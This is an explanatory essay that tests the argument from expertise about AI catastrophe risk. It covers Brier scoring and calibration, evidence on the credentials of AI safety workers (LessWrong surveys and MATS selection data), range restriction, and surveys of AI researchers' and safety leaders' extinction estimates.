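# Expertise among people working on AI risk, and whether it predicts accurate forecasts

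## The argument from expertise and how forecasts are scored

Many of the people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have impressive credentials, meaning visible signs of ability or training such as a prize, a doctorate, a high citation count or a post at a selective institution. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI, has a Nobel Prize and puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. The researchers, policy staff and leaders whose main work is reducing severe harm from AI are less famous. These warnings are forecasts of events that have not happened. Listeners who cannot judge the technical case have to decide how far to trust the people making it, and credentials are the first thing they see.

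In a recent example, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about AI in September 2026. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development and stated that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026) announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* and gave a reason to take it seriously: mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying.

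Set out as premises, and as strongly as its defenders could wish, the argument from expertise runs like this:

1. People working on AI risk are unusually able, going by test scores, technical training or research records.
2. Able people forecast better than less able people.
3. Their advantage holds for distant events without precedent, such as the arrival of AI systems that outperform every human and whatever follows.
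4. So their warnings deserve extra credence, meaning more belief than the same warnings would deserve from people of ordinary ability.

Someone who gave the warning a 2% chance of being true should raise that estimate by some unspecified amount on learning who is behind it. This can hold even if the experts turn out to be wrong. People reason this way about doctors and structural engineers every day, mostly with good results. But that trust rests mostly on a record of whether the doctor's earlier patients recovered and the engineer's earlier bridges are still standing. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so the argument has to rely on premises 2 and 3.

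### The same argument in the hands of sceptics

The argument from expertise can be made just as well for people who dismiss AI risk. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, opens with that award, then reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, introduces the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan as a Berkeley professor emeritus whom the journal *Science* described as the most influential computer scientist. Jordan then calls superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a science-fiction term. He also disputes the other side's expertise, saying that many of the young company staff who worry about extinction "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy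 or the humanities.

Some sceptics have counted experts. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, counts eight AI experts against two who thought such a threat unlikely, then ranks the doubters by citations and h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 9 has nine papers cited at least nine times each.) A decade ago the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a survey under a line about asking "the people who should really know". Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey was badly designed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had answered it and complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his response.

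If both camps are able, premises 2 and 3 support giving more credence to each of two contradictory forecasts, and the increases at least partly cancel. A listener would then have reason to change their view only if the camps differed, for example if one were more able, were larger, or had fewer members who joined because they already held its view. A listener can also accept the first premise without changing their view. Andrew Ng, another leading machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he really respects Hinton and Bengio but still struggles to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. This is consistent if Ng doubts that their ability extends to this kind of question, or thinks his own judgement is as good as theirs.

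Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, don't rest their case on authority either. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Hinton's estimate and the more than 300 AI scientists who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. It then advises readers to weigh both sides' arguments for themselves. This is good advice for people who can do so, but the argument from expertise still matters to people who can't follow the debate, or who can but don't trust their own verdict.

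### Four abilities behind the word "expert"

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because "able" can mean at least four things. General intelligence is the ability to reason through many kinds of unfamiliar problems. Technical skill is the ability to do specialised work, such as proving a theorem or training a neural network. Subject knowledge is knowing the facts about the topic being forecast. Forecasting skill is the ability to assign accurate probabilities to future events.

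Psychologists can measure intelligence, subject knowledge and forecasting skill separately. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who forecast world politics. They tested intelligence with abstract pattern puzzles, short arithmetic problems and trick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. They tested subject knowledge with true-or-false quizzes on current affairs, including topics such as a border dispute between Azerbaijan and Armenia. They measured forecasting skill from the forecasts themselves, once the outcomes were known.

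Timothy Gowers almost certainly has at least two of the four, general intelligence and technical skill, since he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In 2026 he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, had just founded. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he accepted "not because I am an expert", and that until recently his arguments against the danger were the kind that make people who have thought properly about it roll their eyes. So by his own account he had little subject knowledge. His Fields Medal isn't evidence about his forecasting skill either way.

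Gowers thinks mathematicians have the right training to contribute to AI safety. That could be true even if they forecast no better than anyone else, since finding a proof about AI systems doesn't require knowing when those systems will arrive. Green's claim that mathematicians can see the danger for themselves is harder to support. They have seen AI's progress in mathematics at first hand, which gives them real subject knowledge about how fast AI is developing in one field. Judging whether it endangers humanity requires knowledge of many other subjects. The signatories' distance from AI companies addresses a different concern, that the people raising the alarm have a commercial interest in doing so.

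Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a similar distinction between one person's claims. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a critic of such predictions, accepts that Coxon is in a position to report what his colleagues think, but considers some of his other statements outside his expertise. It also isn't obvious which field of expertise is relevant. In 2023, an economist writing in the Star Tribune feared that the public was about to trust "the wrong experts" on AI, and gave Hinton as the leading example.

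*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, considers whether the research success of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun makes them reliable predictors of what superintelligence would do. It credits them with correctly backing neural networks when most of the field was pursuing symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic. But it argues that they chose neural networks largely for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably the wrong explanation of why the networks work, and that, like nearly everyone, they failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the early 2020s. The essay concludes that there are "no real experts in this domain" comparable to the physicists who predicted the power of the atomic bomb. It still gives the three pioneers more weight than most other sources, but advises readers to change their views less in response to any one person's opinion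 than they would in a mature science. That seems a fair reading of the case, though one correct bet on a research method is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and stronger evidence would require many forecasts and a way of scoring them.

### The Brier score

A probability forecast gives a numerical probability for a defined event, usually with a deadline. For example, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. When the deadline comes, such a forecast can be nearer to or further from what happened, but it can be right or wrong only if the number was 0% or 100%.

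Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, supplied the standard way of measuring the distance. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where he wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For each possible outcome of a question, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Add these squares up, then average the totals over all the questions:

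Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every outcome of every question. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 75% to one outcome of a two-outcome question and 25% to the other, and the first outcome happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

| Probability given to the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
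|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Some writers count only the event and not its opposite, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses that version, in which the same 75% forecast scores 0.0625.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is p but reports q can expect a score of 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. A person who believes 75% and reports it can expect a score of 0.375. If the same person reports 100% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.5.

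### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Brier's own example was a set of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Judging that score requires the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A forecaster who knew only that it rains 30% of the time could do no better than to say 30% on every occasion, which would score 0.42. Using a slightly wrong base rate of 20% would score 0.44.

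Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One checks it by sorting forecasts into groups (everything near 10%, everything near 20%) and counting how many of the events in each group happened. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. These forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, though, because they lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, an overconfident person with real insight may rank events in the right order but give probabilities that are all too extreme.

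A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. The base-rate term makes scores on different sets of events hard to compare. If events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 1% for all of them will average about 0.02, almost ten times better than Brier's rain forecasts, with no discrimination at all. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, therefore advises against comparing Brier scores from different samples. The volunteers whom Mellers and colleagues studied could choose easy questions, so the researchers measured each person against others on the same question.

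Human extinction through AI has no base rate of its own, so a forecaster has to use one from a wider class, such as new technologies or species that met a more capable competitor. These classes give very different numbers.

### Why one forecast proves little

If humanity still exists in ten years, Hubinger's 10%, treated as an exact figure, will score 0.02 and a sceptic's 1% will score 0.0002. The sceptic's score will be slightly better, but both forecasters thought survival likely. If humanity no longer exists, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

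The nine-point gap between these forecasts matters in practice. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation, so a nine-point cut would save more than 700 million.

More questions would help, but slowly. For example, two forecasters might predict a long series of unrelated events, each with a true chance of 10%. One says 10% every time, and the other, worse forecaster says 1%. After one question, the worse forecaster has the better score nine times out of ten. The chance that the worse forecaster is ahead falls to 35% after ten questions and 11% after fifty, and is still about 6% after a hundred. To get stable estimates of individual skill, Mellers and colleagues kept only people who had made at least 30 predictions and taken part in both years of the study.

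With enough scored forecasts, researchers can test premise 2 by calculating the correlation between ability and accuracy. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements move together across a group, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation between test scores and Brier scores means that people with higher test scores tend to forecast better. It is easy to read too much into the size of a correlation. If its strength is 0.2 and both measurements follow the usual bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score will be the better forecaster about 56% of the time. At 0.5, the figure is 67%. A correlation describes the people and questions in the study that measured it, so one based on one-year questions doesn't establish premise 3.

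Another way to choose forecasters is by their scores, regardless of credentials. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One of them was a pharmacist, Elaine Rich, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. In the first two years, the tournament's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the longest for 418.

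## Why people working on AI risk tend to have strong credentials

The first premise of the argument from expertise rests on indirect evidence, because nobody has given an intelligence test to a representative group of people working on AI risk. The evidence includes self-reported test scores from readers of a related internet forum, some education data published by a funder, and admissions records from the field's best-known training programme.

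### Test scores on LessWrong

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. Volunteers survey its readers in most years and often ask for their IQ (scaled so that the population averages 100) and their score on the SAT, an American university admissions test with a maximum of 1600. In 2014, respondents reported an average IQ of 138, which about one person in 200 reaches. In 2023, they reported an average IQ of 135 and an average SAT score of 1499, with a median of 1520.

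These averages come from a minority of readers. Only 137 of the 558 people who took the 2023 survey gave an IQ, and people with high scores have more reason to remember and mention them.

A second survey, run in 2023 by Clearer Thinking, the mathematician Spencer Greenberg's website, asked roughly 3,700 people for their IQ scores and gave them cognitive tests. They reported an average IQ of 130 but averaged near 110 on the tests. Greenberg had no population norms for his tests, so he estimated the sample's average from its members' education. The paid online workers averaged 100 by this method, as one would expect of ordinary people, and those who came through social media averaged 120.

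Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the two surveys in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. At first the SAT scores had seemed to confirm the IQs, since a popular online conversion turned LessWrong's average SAT into an IQ of 140. But that conversion simply matches ranks, so that someone in the top 2% on the SAT gets an IQ in the top 2%. The two tests correlate at only about 0.8 to 0.85, and people with exceptional SAT scores therefore tend to have somewhat less exceptional IQs. A better estimate is

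estimated IQ = 100 + 15 × r × z

where r is the correlation and z is the person's distance above the average SAT score, in standard deviations (a measure of spread, equal to 15 points for IQ). Someone two standard deviations above average on the SAT gets 130 from the popular conversion and 124 from this one, if r is 0.8. With this correction and more recent SAT statistics, LessWrong's 140 falls to 132.

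Selective memory added to the error in Greenberg's sample, because people who remembered their SAT score had an average tested IQ of 116, while those who had taken the SAT but forgotten their score averaged 104. People who reported a score from an earlier IQ test claimed 131 on average but tested at 114. Those who claimed higher scores still tended to test higher, with a correlation of 0.54, but the correlation disappeared among people claiming more than 140.

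| | LessWrong, 2014 | Clearer Thinking, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported IQ | 138 | 130 |
| IQ from SAT, popular conversion | 140 | 134 |
| IQ from SAT, corrected conversion | 132 | 124 |
| Tested IQ | no test | 110 |
| Alexander's estimate | about 128 | about 111 |

Alexander's estimate that LessWrong readers have an average IQ of 128 is a judgement. One published correction puts the figure at about 122, and its critics argue for about 130. The readers' reported average of 138 would fall to 121 if they exaggerated by 17 points, as Greenberg's respondents did, but they probably exaggerate less. About 150 of them named a respected test as the source of their score, and this group averaged 140, so dubious internet tests can't explain much of the excess. But Alexander thinks that even respected tests stop being informative above about 135. If the true average is anywhere between 121 and 130,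 the average reader who answers these surveys is still more intelligent than at least nine in ten people.

### From forum readers to the workforce

Most LessWrong readers don't work on AI risk. In the site's 2023 survey, 16% of respondents worked in or studied AI of any kind. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and that slightly more than half of them did technical research.

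LessWrong readers overlap with alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong. Respondents overestimated how much their colleagues value high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much those colleagues value a strong work ethic and people skills. Even people in the field, then, apparently exaggerate how much it prizes intelligence. None of the survey's seven headline findings is about measured ability.

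In a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had studied for their undergraduate degree at one of them, compared with roughly 15% in a broader survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. About 39% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied science, engineering or mathematics.

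But Open Phil had selected these people. It asked well-connected advisers to recommend people with especially valuable careers, and suggested that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to a favoured charity to keep the person from being shut out of the field. It invited 242 people and 217 replied. Many of them worked on preventing pandemics or building up the movement, and the AI safety workforce has grown several-fold since 2020. The figure for everyone now working on AI risk could therefore be well below 61%.

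Applicants to MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, are a more recent and less hand-picked group. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 36% of applicants to its ninth cohort were educated to master's level and 28% to doctoral level. The doctoral share was 8% in the tenth cohort, but the listed categories cover only three-quarters of that cohort's applicants, so the fall may be largely due to how education levels were recorded.

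The first premise therefore looks true if "able" means well educated, and probably true if it means intelligent, though no one has measured the size of the difference. It also matters why so many people in the field have strong credentials, because some of the reasons have little to do with ability.

### The subject and its history

For decades the study of AI risk was theoretical. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s the few people studying AI risk full time worked mostly at two small institutes. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which came to specialise in mathematical logic and decision theory, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. These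 researchers had no dangerous AI systems to experiment on, so their work consisted of long abstract arguments and attracted people who enjoy them. Many had degrees in fields that use such arguments, although Yudkowsky never went to university. Open Phil suspected that so many of its survey respondents had done graduate work at Oxford because the Future of Humanity Institute and another institute like it were there.

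Most technical work is now experimental, which favours a different training. Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 1,683 chose its empirical track. MATS ranked them by giving 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution (mostly machine learning and software engineering, with some mathematics) and 15% to soft skills. Someone without a technical background would struggle to score well, however intelligent.

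### Recruiters and employers

Effective altruism, which supplied many of the field's workers, began at Oxford and recruited heavily at other leading universities. The sample in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* contained a disproportionate number of students from elite institutions. Among respondents living in the US, 11.5% were the first in their family to go to university, whereas a third of all US students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college. Rethink Priorities warns that this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prestigious degrees common in the field partly reflect family background and where the movement recruited.

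Employers have reinforced the pattern. The leading AI companies can choose among very strong candidates, and their safety teams are among the most sought-after places to work in the field. Governments have competed for the same people. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the US AI safety institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of language models on human feedback, and that the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for proposing to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other.

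Credentials also accumulate, since a fellowship may admit someone partly because of their degree, and an AI company may then hire them partly because of the fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that about 80% still worked in AI safety and over 10% had gone on to a second fellowship. Someone with three impressive credentials may therefore have passed only one independent test of ability, if the later selectors relied on the first result.

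### Funders and famous latecomers

Funders have a particular reason to rely on credentials and reputation, because nobody can observe whether a grant lowered the chance of extinction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, which described close-knit networks that depend heavily on trust and reputation.

For its survey, the funder Open Phil had its advisers give each respondent a numerical weight for the expected value of their career. When Open Phil counted people by these weights, the share with scientific or technical training rose from 68% to 75%, while the share from top universities hardly changed. The advisers seem to have valued technical training and attached little importance to an elite university. But this only applies to people already on the survey list, who had to be known to Open Phil or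 one of its advisers.

Hinton and Bengio were eminent for years before AI risk became a main concern of theirs, and neither owed his eminence to a fellowship or funder in AI safety. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio began redirecting his research towards safety at about the same time. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, but for work he had done in the 1980s. Their careers are good evidence that some very able people find the danger credible, but almost no evidence of how able the other thousand or so people in the field are.

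Famous people seem more typical of those working on AI risk than they are, because journalists would rather interview a Nobel laureate than a junior researcher. The 2023 statement on extinction risk has a similar bias. Its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and almost any list drawn up that way would look impressive. The list also leaves out equally eminent people who disagree. This is part of a wider selection problem, in which people enter a group because they already hold the belief in question.

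### How MATS selects its fellows

The MATS fellowship lasts about ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and its mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

The most detailed figures come from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses. They are unsigned, but they use the fellowship's internal records and call its scoring formula "our composite", so the author presumably worked for the fellowship. One analysis, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out about a tenth of them, and language models also produced scores that helped cut the rest to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 people, and 126 received offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%.

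A low acceptance rate is only loose evidence of ability, since it depends on how many people apply as well as on how good they are. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. (This doesn't prove that quality stood still, because mentors may rate each fellow against the others in the same cohort.)

MATS doesn't select purely on conventional credentials either. It advertises for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook". *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its author won a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their CV and a degree from the University of Virginia, which the author doesn't consider a top school. But the CV also included three research papers and an internship at a large technology company, so the applicant was still fairly well credentialed.

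MATS asked applicants to several cohorts to take CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with who got in and how mentors later rated them. It measures how well the scores predicted admission by the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which would be 0.5 for a useless test.

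| Cohort | Applicants | Test and admission (chance of higher score) | Fellows with ratings | Test and mentors' ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The coding test predicted admission fairly well but not mentors' ratings. In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got somewhat lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety (correlations of −0.18 and −0.33), and in the third the correlation was close to zero. Selecting for technical skill evidently doesn't guarantee subject knowledge. Some people in the field worry about this, and one critic has claimed that half of the fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A leader of the programme denies that claim but agrees that mentors increasingly look for skill at carrying out research.

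Other information from the applications predicted mentors' ratings only slightly better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, reviewers' scores and other features, which together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Those figures are probably too high, because with fewer than 70 fellows per cohort, a statistical model can fit some of the noise. The most consistent predictor was a record of publications. Mentors' ratings are also a coarse measure, since a single overall impression explained 60–70% of the variation in the separate marks fellows got for four qualities.

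MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. That may be right, but mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so the results don't show that the test is useless.

### Range restriction

A correlation weakens when everyone in a study has already been selected for high scores, an effect called range restriction. If every fellow scored between 560 and 600 on a 600-point test, for example, the test could hardly separate the good fellows from the bad, though it might still have separated both from applicants who scored 300. Range restriction is severe in MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which covers 87 applicants who took a five-hour engineering test set by Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's composite score correlated with their results at only 0.05, but all 87 had passed several earlier rounds, which left their composite scores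 in a narrow range.

The standard correction, which psychologists call Thorndike's Case 2, estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people selected, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. Suppose a programme admits the top tenth of applicants on a test alone, and the scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation among those admitted will be about 41% of that among all applicants, so u is about 2.43. If the test correlates at 0.23 with performance among those admitted, the corrected correlation among all applicants is 0.5.

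Even with the formula applied, the MATS data don't show that the coding test is a useful predictor. The correlation across the three cohorts combined is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05, and the formula can't make a negative correlation positive. Even if the true correlation among fellows were 0.05 and the restriction were as severe as in the example, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.12.

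However, the formula works only when the programme selects on the test alone, and MATS also considered references, research experience and written answers. An applicant with a poor test score could get in only by being strong in some other way. The Virginia graduate scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores other applicants had posted online, and thought after the interview that a written answer was the main reason for being invited. Among people who get in, low test scores therefore tend to go with strong essays, which hide whatever the test could have predicted.

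This effect can be large. Suppose that among all applicants, later performance correlates at 0.3 with a coding test and at 0.5 with essays, and the test and essay scores are uncorrelated. The programme adds the two scores and admits the top tenth. Among those admitted, the correlation between the test and performance will be about −0.05, and the standard correction will make it slightly more negative. An evaluator who looked only at fellows would conclude that the test is worthless, but dropping it would make admissions worse.

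MATS's figures are about as consistent with that explanation as with the test really being useless. To find out which is right, MATS would have to admit some low scorers at random, or find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere. None of the main AI safety fellowships has published a follow-up of that kind.

Range restriction is a problem when a listener uses credentials to choose between two people who have both passed many selections, such as Hinton and LeCun. The listener may learn very little from a further prize or a higher citation count, even if credentials are informative across the whole population. Research on whether intelligent people forecast better has the same problem, because the volunteers Mellers and colleagues studied all had at least a bachelor's degree. Range restriction does not affect the first premise, which compares people working on AI risk with the general public.

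## Whether more expert people are more worried about AI

The investor Paul Graham has claimed that people who understand AI well worry about it more than people who understand it poorly. If so, expertise would be a reason to trust the warnings over the reassurances. Someone asked for data on the claim in a LessWrong thread, *Is this true?*, and got mostly anecdotes. One reply said that many machine-learning researchers had entered the field because of LessWrong, so their worry wasn't independent evidence. The better surveys suggest that whether experts worry more depends on what they are expert in.

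### Surveys of AI authors

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, offered most of them $50, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

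| What the question asked for | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that advances in AI will ever wipe out humanity, or disempower it just as severely and permanently | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind, yet its median was higher. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between 5% and 10%.

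All respondents also got a broader question, which was how likely the long-run result would be to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was again 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. In a similar survey of AI authors in 2019, the median for this outcome was 2%.

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace addresses this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is a good answer to the claim that activists produced the result, but it doesn't make 5% an accurate forecast,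 and Grace agrees that the experts' predictions are unreliable. She also suspects that many respondents were thinking more of a permanent loss of human control than of everyone dying.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the 2023 figures remain a common benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared them with 241 language models' answers to the same question.

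### Citations, experience and time spent thinking

If research success helped people see the danger, the most successful researchers should be the most worried. Grace and colleagues tested this by counting how many people in each group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
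| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Citation counts make almost no difference to how worried researchers are. Experience makes a small difference, with the longest-serving researchers about ten percentage points less likely than average to give a probability of 5% or more. Authors with over 1,000 citations answered the survey at 69% of the base rate, so these figures are less informative about the most eminent researchers than about everyone else.

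Respondents who had thought more about the subject tended to be more worried. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it "little" or "very little". (On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, both groups had a median of 5%.) Grace and colleagues aren't sure how to interpret this. Thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it more because it worries them.

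Most AI researchers would probably reject Graham's claim. In the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. This is compatible with their own median of 5%, since the public may worry about different things, or for worse reasons.

An elite education doesn't reliably go with more worry either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. When a student association polled Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. The polls differ in date and method, and people can call something a priority without thinking it likely, but a gap of about 30 points is hard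 to reconcile with the idea that able people are generally more worried.

### AI safety leaders

People who work on AI risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published answers from the 59 people who consented but did not report a response rate. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

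That question covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it isn't quite the one the AI authors answered. AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. These differences may explain some of the gap between 25% and 5%. But the organisers also warned that people who work on existential risk have mostly already concluded that it deserves their attention. One critic went further, complaining that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, circulated memos by some of the most influential among them, and then surveyed the group. The organisers accepted that the effect was real but thought the critic had exaggerated it.

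### Does knowledge produce concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on the question in its title. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom had been on the fellowship that paid for the survey.

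Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running. Field wrote in the summary that 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

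In this sample, the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself.

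Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, sceptics who learned more would become more worried, and the opinions of those who hadn't should count for less. But it could equally be that people who are already worried read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, just as believers in astrology know more about rising signs than astronomers do. A sceptic who decided within ten minutes that the idea was silly would have no reason to learn its terms.

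A correlation of −0.23 is also weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. The difference between the few safety researchers and everyone else could explain the whole correlation. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, which seems plausible, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.24 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated within each profession.

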